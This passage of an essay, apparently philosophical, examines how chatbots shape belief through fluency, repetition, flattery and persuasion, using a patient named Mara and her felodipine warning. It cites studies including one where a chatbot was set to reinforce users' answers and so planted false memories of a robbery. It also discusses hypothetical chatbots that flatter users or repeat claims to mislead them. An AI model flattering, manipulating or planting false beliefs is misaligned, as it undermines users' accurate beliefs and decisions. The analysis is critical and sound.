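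In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions and could revise their answers after seeing a model's. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose much more than that improvement justified. The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled when they saw only the model's answer, and nearly tripled when they also saw the model's stated confidence. When that stated confidence was between 80% and 90%, the model's answers made people more overconfident without making them more accurate.

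This is a serious problem, but fluency may not be its cause. People might become overconfident because they overestimate how much the model knows. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to vary the length or smoothness of an answer while keeping its content the same. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) comes closer by comparing bare outputs with increasingly full written explanations. Average confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90 with the fullest explanations. But the judges appear to have been AI models such as GPT-4o, and the fuller explanations added information as well as words.

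However, longer answers don't always persuade people more, and when they do raise confidence, they sometimes raise accuracy too. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, shorter replies persuaded people about as well as longer ones. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether to trust something, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%, so the extra confidence may have been justified.

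A researcher also has to choose the questions carefully. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an answer without sources or an explanation were more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. But the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers were probably the more plausible ones.

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests why fluency in particular could mislead people. A person who speaks fluently about a complicated subject has usually thought about it and knows it well, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is making something up. Maynard calls this fluency an "honest non-signal" because it is real but doesn't indicate knowledge as it would in a person. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental finding, and Maynard allows that people may learn to discount AI systems'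 fluency, much as they learned to discount advertising.

### Whether familiarity is evidence

Reber and Unkelbach think that treating fluency as a sign of truth is justified if most of the statements people meet are true. They use Bayes' rule and consider only statements that a person has met before:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

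If repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, P(fluent | true) equals P(fluent | false). These terms then cancel in Bayes' theorem, and P(true | fluent) equals P(true), the share of true statements among those the person has encountered. If 90% of those statements are true, a fluent one has a 90% chance of being true.

Their own worked example gives 58% because it counts correct rejections as well as correct acceptances. In an earlier experiment, people had judged about 60% of repeated statements to be true. Suppose someone meets 100 repeated statements, of which 90 are true, and accepts 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. She accepts 54 truths and 6 falsehoods, and rejects 36 truths and 4 falsehoods, so she is right 58 times out of 100. Mara has accepted the warning, so the relevant figure for her is the share of accepted statements that are true, which is 54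 out of 60, still 90%.

The table keeps the 60% acceptance rate and varies the share of true statements, using invented figures.

| Repeated statements that are true | True statements among the 60 she accepts | Correct judgments out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 (90%) | 58 |
| 50% | 30 (50%) | 50 |
| 10% | 6 (10%) | 42 |

If half the claims people hear are true, familiarity is no better than a coin toss for judging whether a claim is true, and if fewer than half are true, it is worse. Reber and Unkelbach count a cue as reliable if it does better than chance, which is a low standard for advice about medicines.

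Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons for thinking that a high share of the statements people hear are true. People usually say what they believe. There are many wrong figures for the height of a pyramid and only one right one, so the right one should come up more often than any particular wrong one. Errors in encyclopedias also seem to be rare. These reasons are plausible for most of what people hear in ordinary life, but they accept that marketing and political campaigns are exceptions.

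Their argument has a further limitation. Once the two fluency terms cancel, Mara can infer from a statement's fluency only that she has probably met it before, which doesn't help her distinguish the true statements she has met from the false ones. Fluency would help if true statements were easier to process for some other reason, and Reber and Unkelbach suggest that they may be, because they fit together better. But *Truth feels easy* reports experiments in which people found true statements easier to read only if they knew whether the statements were true. The ease seems to depend on what people already believe, so it can hardly provide independent support for those beliefs.

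Whoever decides what to repeat also decides how reliable familiarity is as a cue to truth. If the breakfast-drink company's chatbot repeats 100 claims to Mara, they will sound equally familiar whether 90 of them are true or 50. Ye and colleagues found that the illusory truth effect was about as large in studies with few true statements as in studies with many. People can learn to adjust. In an experiment by Unkelbach, participants saw statements they knew to be true or false, with the false ones in easy-to-read colours, and afterwards they treated ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. But Mara usually can't tell which of the chatbot's claims are false, as those participants could in training.

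The company can mislead her even if most of its claims are true. It could make 90 of its 100 claims true and use the other ten to spread falsehoods about rival drinks. If she believed whatever felt familiar, she would be right 90% of the time but wrong about all ten claims the company most wants her to believe.

Repetition can also make one source feel like several. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each source is right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no question, and Mara starts with a credence of 0.5. If three independent sources say yes, she should move to about 0.98. If one chatbot says yes three times, she should move only to 0.8, the same as if it had said yes once. If she only vaguely remembers hearing the claim before, she can't tell which of these happened.

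### Nudges as implicit reasons

Neil Levy offers a more general defence of influence that doesn't rely on explicit argument. He discusses nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any or significantly changing the incentives. For example, a surgeon might tell a patient that four out of five people are free of cancer five years after an operation, rather than that one in five is not. According to Parmer (2022) in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Levy holds that nudges bring certain considerations to our attention and dispose us to give them the weight they deserve. On this view, a nudge can offer us reasons that nobody states as reasons.

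On Levy's account, the chatbot would imply to Mara that grapefruit juice matters by repeating the reminder, since a careful pharmacist wouldn't keep mentioning it otherwise. If Mara responds to this, even without putting it into words, she is in effect taking the chatbot's word, which is a proper basis if she has good reason to trust it. Her belief would then be better based than it first appeared. But she might believe the warning just as firmly if she had seen it on the side of a bus, in which case she isn't responding to anything the chatbot has implied.

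Parmer sympathises with Levy but doubts that this is enough. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy treats such cases as misfires by mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons. Parmer replies that we can't assess this until we know more about what the mechanisms are and when they work properly. Fluency raises the same problem. When a false claim sounds familiar, it is hard to say whether the mechanism has misfired or has worked normally in an environment that somebody has filled with false claims.

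Parmer also raises a worry that applies even if Levy is right. Many of the mental shortcuts that nudges rely on are good rules for reasoning, and a designer can exploit them for that reason. If trusting familiar statements is usually sensible, a company that knows this can lead Mara to the belief it wants while she reasons quite well. Defending fluency as a reasonable cue may therefore help show that Mara made no mistake, but the company could still have manipulated her.

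### Repairing the basing condition

The simplest response is to count fluency, like a compliment, as a poor basis for belief. Mara's belief in the repeated warning then fails the basing condition, even if the chatbot means well. A pupil who uses spaced revision, going over the same facts at increasing intervals, can still meet the condition. If he believes what is on his flashcards because they came from a good textbook, the repetition only helps him remember it.

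Clear writing passes for a similar reason. When an explanation of the enzyme is clear, the clarity helps convince Mara only by helping her follow the argument. Clarity becomes a poor basis for her belief only if smooth sentences lead her to accept steps she hasn't followed.

A complete ban still seems too strict. Most people can't remember where they learned that Paris is the capital of France, and part of their confidence may come from having heard it so often. They heard or read it from thousands of people, few of whom had any reason to mislead them, so its familiarity is quite good evidence that it is true.

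Another possibility is to accept fluency as a basis unless the persuader exploits it. This matches our intuitions in many cases, such as that the breakfast-drink company exploits fluency but a teacher who repeats the periodic table or a writer who revises a paragraph until it is clear does not. However, exploitation is hard to define. A health service may repeat a true warning precisely because repetition makes people believe it. That seems acceptable if the service would drop the warning when the evidence changed, which suggests that the test is whether the persuader would still have repeated the claim if it had been false.

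If so, this repair adds little to the test of the persuader's dispositions. It also makes Mara's basis depend on facts she can't see, since the company's reminder and the pharmacy's could feel the same to her. And it doesn't cover bad cues that nobody exploits. An honest chatbot might repeat a myth because it was common in the training data. The myth would sound familiar to the chatbot's users, and they would have no better reason to believe it than if somebody had planned the repetition.

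The third option is to require that the belief would survive learning how it arose. If Mara gives up her belief in the warning when somebody tells her that she holds it mainly because she has read it 40 times, the belief presumably had no other support. A pupil who learns that his flashcards made the facts feel familiar can keep believing them, because he knows where the cards came from. A reader who learns that the author worked hard to be clear has no reason to change her mind about the argument. The bar customer who learns of the subliminal pretzel message might well start to doubt that there are pretzels.

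Disclosure is an unreliable test if we apply it literally, because a belief might survive only because the person ignored what was disclosed. Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest that people who know the true source of a feeling of familiarity may stop mistaking it for truth. But in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, general warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Telling people that a particular statement was false when they first encountered it did work, and on average reversed the effect of repetition, but this informed them about the claim rather than about how their belief arose. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, explaining how language models work had no significant effect on how much people trusted them.

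We could ask instead whether the belief would survive if Mara took the disclosure properly into account, but the disclosure may give her a new basis for it. On hearing that the chatbot has repeated the warning 40 times, she might consider for the first time that it has a good record on medicines, and keep her belief for that reason. This would show that she had a good reason available, not that she had been relying on it. Miss Not, the juror who convicted Mansour because he looked suspicious, could pass the same test by relying now on the evidence she heard at the trial.

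Disclosure is a better test of the influence than of the belief. An influence passes if the persuader could openly explain the method without making it less effective. A teacher can tell pupils that she repeats the cards because people forget, and the cards will work just as well. The pharmacy's chatbot can tell Mara that it repeats the warning because patients often overlook it, and that the details are in her leaflet. The breakfast-drink company could hardly tell her that it repeats the warning because repetition is persuasive, and that it would do the same whatever tablet she took.

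## Manipulated beliefs that persist after the manipulation ends

Suppose in the flattery version Mara deletes the chatbot the same evening. A year later she still takes her tablet with water, although she has forgotten the compliment that persuaded her. The effect of a few seconds of flattery could last for as long as she takes felodipine.

Her story could continue in three ways. She might never learn that the compliment persuaded her. She might learn this, perhaps because the developer admits training the system to flatter people, and keep the belief anyway. Or she might later read the leaflet in the box and find good reasons for what she already believes.

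Safety doesn't distinguish between these cases. If her method was to accept what a reliable chatbot told her, her belief could not easily have been false, whatever she later learns about the flattery. But whether her belief meets the basing condition can change over time. It starts out badly based. If she never learns of the flattery, it may still have no good basis a year later, because she remembers no argument for it. If she learns of the flattery and keeps the belief, she is in a worse position, because she now also has a reason to doubt it. If she reads the leaflet and relies on it, her belief becomes well based.

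Mara's belief would therefore always fail a basing test applied only to the original conversation, even if she later understood the leaflet well enough to explain it to a neighbour. But an auditor who tested the belief only now might miss the flattery, because Mara would probably say she avoids grapefruit juice because of something she once read.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false, as Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) showed in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. In two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, participants were told that they had done well or badly on an unfamiliar task. The experimenters then explained that they had decided the result in advance and at random. Participants still judged their own ability partly by the false result.

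In the second experiment, observers who watched the task and overheard the debriefing also kept their first impressions of the participants, so pride can't be the whole explanation. A fuller debriefing, in which the experimenters also described how such impressions persist, generally corrected the participants' views of themselves.

People may keep a manipulated belief after the manipulation ends partly because they have thought of their own reasons for it. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Some participants also wrote an explanation of the link. The experimenters then revealed that they had made up the cases, but the beliefs survived. The results suggested that people's explanations helped to sustain them.

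Both conclusions are easy to explain, since a bold firefighter might reach people sooner and a cautious one might avoid getting trapped. The explanation can feel like an independent reason, but a participant who had read the opposite cases would probably have explained the opposite conclusion just as well. A chatbot that asked Mara to explain in her own words why grapefruit juice might be dangerous could leave her with a reason like this.

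Retracted information can also keep affecting people who accept the retraction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert made it well known in the 1990s with experiments in which people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet was empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint when they explained the fire.

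The meta-analysis *Debunking* combined 52 samples totaling 6,878 people. Corrections had a large effect (1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations), but the misinformation still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations afterwards. That remaining effect was stronger when people had themselves come up with reasons for the false claim.

Researchers still dispute how well corrections work outside such experiments. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, which covered 60,861 people, found no significant effect on average. Butler and colleagues (2025) objected that corrections of science misinformation do work, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) replied.

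### False memories from a chatbot

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot could plant false memories that last. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. An "AI police chatbot" then asked some of them 25 questions, five of which contained false details. One was about a security camera where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The researchers had told the chatbot's language model to agree with and reinforce people's answers, so if someone said yes, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and elaborated on the car.

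In a memory test immediately afterward, people who had talked to this chatbot accepted 36.4% of the false details on average. The average was 26.8% for people who got the same questions from a scripted chatbot that gave no feedback, 21.6% for people who got them in a survey, and 10.8% for people who went directly to the test.

A week later, the figure for the first group was almost unchanged at 36.8%. But it had risen to 20.4% among people whom nobody had tried to mislead, so the gap between these two groups shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4. The averages also don't show whether the same people kept the same false memories.

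In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021), unlike Chan and colleagues, tried to correct the false memories they had created, though they didn't use a chatbot. In their second study, 439 students watched a video of a staged crime, and leading questions gave some of them false details about the colour of a woman's jacket and the item a thief had stolen. One group then got no debriefing. Another got a typical debriefing, which said that the study had contained misinformation. A third got an enhanced one, which also explained how memory errors happen and named the false detail about the stolen item, but not the one about the jacket. The table shows how many of the people who initially accepted each false detail still accepted it about a week later.

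| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen item (named in the enhanced debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Jacket (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

The 18% comes from a group of fewer than 30 people, but the contrast with the jacket is striking. Explaining how memory goes wrong made little difference unless the researchers also told people which memory was wrong. This is compatible with the success of the fuller debriefing in 1975, because those participants had only one belief to reconsider, their opinion of how well they had done. The students who watched the video couldn't tell which of their many memories to doubt. Costello and colleagues also gave people a specific correction after GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, and it more than reversed the effect.

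Correcting a false belief may not remove every effect of the manipulation. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment in which a misleading interview gave people false memories of a childhood balloon ride. After debriefing, over half of these people retracted the memory. Another 38% no longer believed that the ride had happened but still seemed to remember it, which psychologists call a nonbelieved memory. The second group no longer has the planted belief, so the basing condition no longer applies, but the image of the balloon might still make related claims feel familiar.

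### Whether the origin still counts

Philosophers disagree about whether the compliment counts against Mara's belief once she has forgotten the compliment. On historical views it does, because how a belief arose affects its standing now. On current-state views, only what she has to go on today matters. On one such view, which Brian Hedden calls time-slice rationality, what a person should believe at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time.

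Theories of basing divide in a similar way. In *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, Bondy and Carter distinguish a causal-history account, on which a belief is based on the reasons that led to it, from a causal-sustaining account, on which it is based on the reasons that keep it in place. They find the causal-sustaining account more plausible because people forget their original reasons or decide they were bad. They add that a forgotten reason can still help explain why someone holds a belief.

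Current-state views seem to let forgetting improve a belief's standing too easily. While Mara remembers the compliment, she has some reason to distrust her belief. Once she forgets it, she is in the same position as a patient who followed a sound explanation and then forgot the explanation. A time-slice theorist can say that the two patients are equally rational, since neither can tell which of them she is. That seems a fair judgment of the patients, but it doesn't make it any better to have flattered Mara.

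Historical views have the opposite difficulty of explaining how a belief can recover from a bad start. But the past can also be used to defend beliefs. Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that people should retain beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, even when their present evidence no longer does.

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman explains why it is hard to require people to give up discredited beliefs. He read the debriefing experiments as evidence that people don't keep track of which beliefs support which. Doyle explains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) that people who don't keep track of this can't tell when new evidence undermines their original grounds for a belief.

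Harman therefore rejected what he called the foundations theory, which requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to abandon beliefs that lack an adequate one. According to a review by Feldman (1989), his objection was that people can't remember most of their justifications and shouldn't clutter their minds by trying, so the theory would require them to give up most of what they believe. Under his alternative, a coherence theory, people should abandon a belief only if they positively believe their reasons for it are no good.

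Suppose the developer announces that throughout last spring its chatbot flattered people into accepting its answers. To act on this, Mara would have to remember which of her beliefs came from those conversations and why she accepted each one. She is in much the same position as the students who learned that the questions had contained misinformation but not that the jacket was part of it.

Not everyone has this excuse. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that keeping a belief after a debriefing is irrational even on a coherence theory, because the debriefing has positively undermined the person's grounds. The participants in the 1975 experiments knew which belief had lost its support. By the same standard, Mara has an excuse if she can't connect the announcement with grapefruit juice, but not if she remembers the compliment and disregards it.

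Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, also objects that keeping track of reasons is hard only in practice. A computer can do it by deleting a belief and then any others that depended on it and have no independent support. In 1979, Doyle had already described a program that kept such records. A chatbot's logs could provide some of these records for Mara, since they would show which answers came with a compliment, but not which answers she believed or what she has read since.

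Feldman thinks Harman overlooked the obvious possibility that people often gain a new justification after losing the original one. Feldman could not remember how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was generally right about prominent politicians and that nobody had recently corrected him on this point. He thinks he would be unjustified in believing that next Sunday would be sunny if he had neither a forecast nor a similar record of being right to support the belief.

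A year without correction would support Mara's belief in the same way if she had mentioned it to her pharmacist. It would give little support if she had told only people who know nothing about felodipine, or if she still got all her medical information from the same chatbot.

Epistemic conservatives, as McGrath defines them, hold that merely retaining a belief gives it some positive standing. This seems too generous for manipulated beliefs, because a manipulator could then give a belief some standing just by getting someone to keep it.

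A reasonable compromise, which goes beyond what any of these philosophers says, is to count a manipulated belief's origin against it for as long as only memory sustains it. Memory can preserve a belief, but it doesn't improve the belief's basis. Once Mara holds the belief for another reason that supports it well, the compliment no longer counts against it.

### Re-basing the belief on the leaflet

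In the third continuation, Mara reads the warning in the leaflet and nods. She now has a good reason for her belief, but like the juror Miss Not, she may not base her belief on it. One test is whether she would drop the belief if the leaflet no longer supported it.

If the manufacturer withdrew the warning, that would be evidence that the juice is harmless, so she might change her mind whatever her belief had been based on. A better case is an undercutting defeater, which would remove the warning's support for her belief without suggesting that the juice is harmless. She might discover, for example, that the leaflet belongs to another drug and got into her box by mistake.

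Since either the leaflet or her liking for the chatbot might be enough alone, we also have to ask what she would do if she stopped liking the chatbot:

| She learns that the leaflet is for another drug | She stops liking the chatbot | What her belief seems to rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the belief | Keeps it | The leaflet |
| Keeps it | Drops it | Her liking for the chatbot |
| Drops it | Drops it | Both together |
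| Keeps it | Keeps it | Either one, or neither |

In the last case, we would have to take away both supports at once. If she then dropped the belief, the leaflet had been enough by itself, and under McCain's definition, her belief is based on the leaflet. If she kept the belief, she probably holds it from habit or for reasons she has thought up since.

Mara's opinion about her reasons can't replace this test. Jonathan Schaffer imagined a "debasing demon" that makes people believe something on a bad basis, such as a guess, and later makes it seem to them that they had a good one. Bondy and Carter argue that no such demon is possible. On a doxastic theory of basing, for example, the demon's victim would gain a good basis just by coming to think that she had one. That theory makes repair too easy for judging influence, because a flattering chatbot could repair Mara's belief just by convincing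 her that she had relied on the explanation of the enzyme all along.

The test also can't show that the new reason is a good one, and a planted belief can affect which reasons a person finds. Suppose Mara searches online for "why grapefruit juice is dangerous with blood pressure tablets". To use invented numbers, she has a 95% chance of finding an alarming article if the juice affects her tablet, and a 90% chance if it doesn't, because so many articles discuss other tablets. If her credence that the juice affects her tablet was 0.5 before the search, finding such an article should raise it only to about 0.51.

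If instead her leaflet has a 95% chance of carrying a warning when the juice affects the tablet and a 5% chance when it doesn't, reading the warning should raise her credence to 0.95. It doesn't matter that she opened the leaflet hoping to confirm what she already thought, as long as she would have noticed and accepted a leaflet that contradicted her. She might not have, because people on opposite sides of a question often disagree more after seeing the same mixed evidence.

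AI systems can make this problem worse. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) discusses Claire, who grew up in a racist environment believing that white people are superior and later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. A manipulator might use AI to target her with propaganda. Her social media might leave out other voices, without anyone intending it. Or an AI system might show her a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, and she might keep her belief because of it, even if the link isn't causal. If she would now drop the belief without that correlation, she has re-based it, but on another bad reason.

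A new reason, even one as good as Mara's leaflet, improves only her belief. The chatbot still changed her mind with a compliment, and its developer can't take credit for reasons she found elsewhere. Likewise, a chatbot that persuaded her with a sound explanation did nothing wrong, even if she later forgets the explanation and keeps the belief out of stubbornness.

The original influence may also outlast the conversation. If Mara keeps using the flattering chatbot and it chooses what she reads about her medicine over the next year, we have to judge those choices too. Her new reasons may be no more independent than a second answer from the same system.

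A developer that discovers the flattery may also owe her a correction. Greenspan and Loftus's results suggest that the correction should name the particular answer, because a general apology would probably change little. But it shouldn't say that the answer was false, since she might then start drinking grapefruit juice again. The developer could tell her that the chatbot flattered her just before she accepted its answer about felodipine, and that she should check the answer against the leaflet in the box.

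## Beliefs that were sound when formed and later lose their standing

In the sound-argument version, Mara's belief is sound when she forms it, because she bases it on a reliable chatbot's correct explanation. Suppose she still believes it five years later.

By then, Mara's belief may have lost its standing, even though it was sound when she formed it. Her doctor may have moved her to a tablet that the juice doesn't affect. The web may have filled up with convincing nonsense about grapefruit. She may have forgotten the explanation. Or she may have learned something that casts doubt on it, such as that the chatbot's drug database contained many errors in the month she asked. A flattered patient's belief can change in the opposite direction, starting out unsound and later becoming sound.

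### When the fact changes

If Mara's new tablet doesn't interact with the juice but she still believes that her tablet does, her belief is now false and therefore unsafe. It may have been safe when she formed it, because a belief can be safe at one time and unsafe at another.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who reads in a newspaper in May 2009 that London will host the 2012 Olympics. In one possible world, the British economy later collapses and the Games don't take place. That world may differ greatly from ours by 2012, but it can still count as close, because closeness depends on how similar the two worlds are when the person forms the belief. So if the collapse could easily have happened, the person's belief was unsafe from the start, even though it turned out to be true.

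The wording of Mara's belief matters for the same reason. "Felodipine and grapefruit juice don't mix" will stay true whatever her doctor prescribes, but "I can't drink grapefruit juice for the rest of my life" was unsafe from the start if her doctor was quite likely to change the tablet. A chatbot that names the drug therefore gives her a more durable belief than one that just tells her to avoid the juice.

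Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, argues that present dangers, but not past ones, make a belief unsafe. A man who finds his gas mask just before poisonous gas reaches him is safe when he breathes in, even if he came close to dying. In Bogardus's reliable clock example, the danger is still present when Smith reads the time, because a nearby radioactive isotope could stop the clock at any moment. Bogardus concludes that Smith knows the time although her belief is unsafe.

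Bogardus is less sure about a case from Anthony Brueckner and Marcello Oreste Fiocco, in which a citizen believes, one millisecond before Lincoln dies, that Lincoln is president. Here the fact itself is about to change, whereas in Smith's case the threat is to her method. Mara is in a similar position to the citizen on the morning before her doctor changes the prescription. She formed her belief properly, but it is about to become false.

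### Remembering as a method

To judge Mara's belief after five years, we have to decide what her method is now. Her method may still be accepting the chatbot's explanation, with her memory only storing the result, or remembering may be a new method that must itself be safe.

The Encyclopedia's treatment of memory supports the second answer. Someone who recalls going to the gym yesterday knows that he went only if there is no close world in which he didn't go but thinks he did. By this standard, Mara's belief could become unsafe just because her memory is poor. If she could easily have confused grapefruit with cranberry, or her blood-pressure tablet with another medicine, she could easily have ended up believing something false, however good the original explanation was.

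Forgetting the warning completely is different. Matthews's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (2023) describes Pritchard's example of a student who remembers that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066 but whose confidence varies for no good reason. In some close worlds she doubts herself and forms no belief about the date. This counted against her under Pritchard's earlier condition, because she could easily have failed to form a true belief. Under his newer one, only false beliefs count against her, so she can know the date. Similarly, Mara's belief isn't unsafe just because she might easily have forgotten it.

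Together, the two answers imply that a remembered belief is safe only if the original method was safe and memory could not easily have distorted the result. But this condition doesn't account for changes in the world. A good memory is enough for the date of the Battle of Hastings, because that date can't change. But a rule about a patient's medicine can go out of date, so believing what she once learned about her tablet is a method that gets riskier each year unless she also notices when her prescription changes.

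### Forgotten grounds

In Alvin Goldman's example of forgotten evidence in *Internalism Exposed* (1999), Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the *New York Times* and believed in them on that basis. She still believes in them but can't remember where she learned about them. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified, but that it would not be if she had got it from the *National Inquirer*, a tabloid, even if she had the same thoughts and memories today.

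On this view, Mara's belief keeps its good standing when she forgets the enzyme. McCain's definition seems less favourable to her, because it depends on the reasons that sustain the belief now. Under the compromise, a manipulated belief's origin counts against it for as long as only memory sustains the belief. This supports Mara's belief, because if a forgotten compliment can still count against a belief, a forgotten explanation should be able to count in favour of one.

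Forgetting the grounds for her belief need not make it badly based, but it makes her less likely to notice when the belief becomes false. While she remembered that the problem was an enzyme in the small intestine, she could see why the answer might be different for another tablet. Once she remembers only "no grapefruit", a change of prescription may not strike her as relevant.

### Evidence she has not seen

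Suppose Mara reads that the chatbot's drug database was full of errors in the month she asked. She now has an undercutting defeater, and if she ignores it, she no longer holds the belief properly. This is true even if the felodipine entry was correct, because she has no way of knowing that it was.

The case is harder to judge if the news is everywhere and she has missed it. In *Thought* (1973), Gilbert Harman imagines that somebody assassinates a political leader. The leader's associates fear a coup, so they announce on national television that the bullet killed somebody else. A reporter who saw the shooting has already phoned in the true story, and Jill reads it in the paper. Everyone else has heard the denial. Harman thinks Jill doesn't know that the leader is dead. He finds it implausible that she could know this only because she lacks evidence that everyone else has.

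Safety doesn't easily explain this verdict. Jill could easily have turned on the television, and she would then have doubted the newspaper or believed the broadcast. But she would not have formed a false belief by reading an eyewitness's report.

If Harman is right, people can destroy Mara's knowledge with a lie she never hears. For example, juice producers could advertise that the interaction is a myth while she is on holiday. This seems to give liars too much power. Bogardus also has an example of someone who keeps her knowledge despite evidence she hasn't encountered. She sees a computer on her desk. Unknown to her, someone injected her that morning with a drug that normally makes people hallucinate computers, along with an antidote that kept it from affecting her. If she learned only about the drug, she would have to doubt her eyes, but she hasn't, and she seems to know that the computer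 is there.

Perhaps evidence a person doesn't have matters only if she should have come across it. An unopened letter from Mara's pharmacist about the faulty database would then count against her belief, but a rumour on an obscure forum would not.

### Fakes that arrive later

Convincing falsehoods could also threaten Mara's belief by making it unsafe. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) compares deepfakes, AI-generated videos of events that never happened, to the façades that surround Henry's barn. Someone who watches a genuine video may have a true but unsafe belief, because she could easily have watched a fake.

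Matthews describes Derek, a radiologist who correctly concludes that a scan shows no tumour. A hacker has added fake tumours to the other scans in the batch, so Derek could easily have been wrong about another patient. Matthews argues that Derek doesn't know his patient's scan is clear, just as Henry doesn't know he sees a barn. He then considers versions with only one fake, and argues that Pritchard's theory leads to scepticism about online videos in general.

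Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, thinks that fakes can threaten knowledge even if none exist, as long as they are likely to exist in that environment. He also describes Don Fallis's account, which compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes that look like venomous coral snakes. The more king snakes there are, the less a snake's colours reveal about whether it is dangerous. Similarly, deepfakes raise the chance of seeing a video of an event that never took place, so a video is weaker evidence that the event did take place.

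In all of these cases, people form beliefs when fakes are already around or likely to be, whereas Mara formed hers earlier. Suppose Henry sees a real barn on Monday, the county puts up façades on Tuesday, and on Wednesday he remembers the barn at home. He still seems to know that he saw one. The façades could mislead him if he drove through the county again, but they don't make his memory from Monday unreliable. Likewise, many fake doctors recommending grapefruit juice need not make Mara's old belief unsafe.

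If Mara now goes back online to confirm what she remembers, she replaces a belief from a reliable source with one that could easily have been wrong. She would do better to read the leaflet. If she can't remember whether she learned about the juice before or after the fakes appeared, she has some reason to doubt her memory too.

### The argument from super-persuasive AI

Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that persuasive AI could undercut beliefs people form through argument, even when the arguments are good. *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (McKenna, 2026) sets out Deller's argument as follows. Developers can train language models for persuasion more easily than for truth, because people can tell when something has persuaded them but often can't tell whether it is true. Models will therefore get better at arguing for any conclusion, and many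 of the persuasive arguments in circulation will have false conclusions or give no good reason for true ones. The persuasiveness of an argument will then no longer indicate that it is good, so people will have an undercutting defeater for beliefs they hold because they found an argument persuasive.

Deller compares persuasive arguments to diamonds. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat. Moissanite, a cheaper stone, passes the same test, so when manufacturers began to mass-produce it in the 1990s, passing stopped being good evidence that a stone was a diamond. Deller's argument doesn't rely on the mere possibility of error, which has always existed.

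McKenna agrees about the danger but thinks it comes from the number of arguments, not their power. The fake arguments only have to be numerous and persuasive enough to pass as good ones. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 persuasive arguments about a disputed claim are in circulation, and 80 of them are good. AI systems then add 900 more that are no more persuasive than the old ones, half for the claim and half against it. At most 450 of the new arguments can have a true conclusion, so at most 530 of the 1,000 are good, and the share of good arguments falls from 80% to 53% or less. McKenna's earlier paper, *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), describes AI as already about as persuasive as humans in many contexts.

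The arguments are also cheap to produce. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian report of a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, estimates that computing for a moderately funded campaign of persuasive chatbots would cost about $50,000. It adds that such a campaign might struggle to keep voters talking, since the researchers who measured the chatbots' persuasive effect had to pay people to take part.

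The most damaging objection is that Deller's argument would also imply that nobody can learn from intellectuals. McKenna points out that intellectuals have always argued persuasively for incompatible conclusions, so many of their arguments must be bad, yet few people think that nobody can learn from them. *Yours Is Not A World of Reason* strengthens this objection by arguing that people choose whom to listen to on abstract subjects mainly for status, loyalty and entertainment, and only weakly for the quality of their arguments. If so, bad arguments have always been common among the persuasive ones.

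McKenna thinks Deller's best answer is that human arguments are scarce, because they take time and effort to produce. Scarcity gives people time to examine the arguments they meet, but it doesn't make those arguments better. Five bad arguments in ten is the same proportion as 500 in a thousand. The defeater therefore looks serious for someone who accepts whatever she finds persuasive, but much weaker for someone who can check it. For example, the pupil who multiplies 7 by 13 can rely on her calculation however many bad arguments about prime numbers are in circulation.

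Deller could reply that people can rarely check. He thinks that if they become more vigilant to protect themselves, either AI will still persuade them or they will reject good arguments along with bad ones. Stafford notes in *Language models are persuasive* that models that argued about the 2024 US presidential election in experiments most often used politeness and evidence, which is somewhat reassuring. But the conspiracy experiments showed that chatbots can persuade people of falsehoods too.

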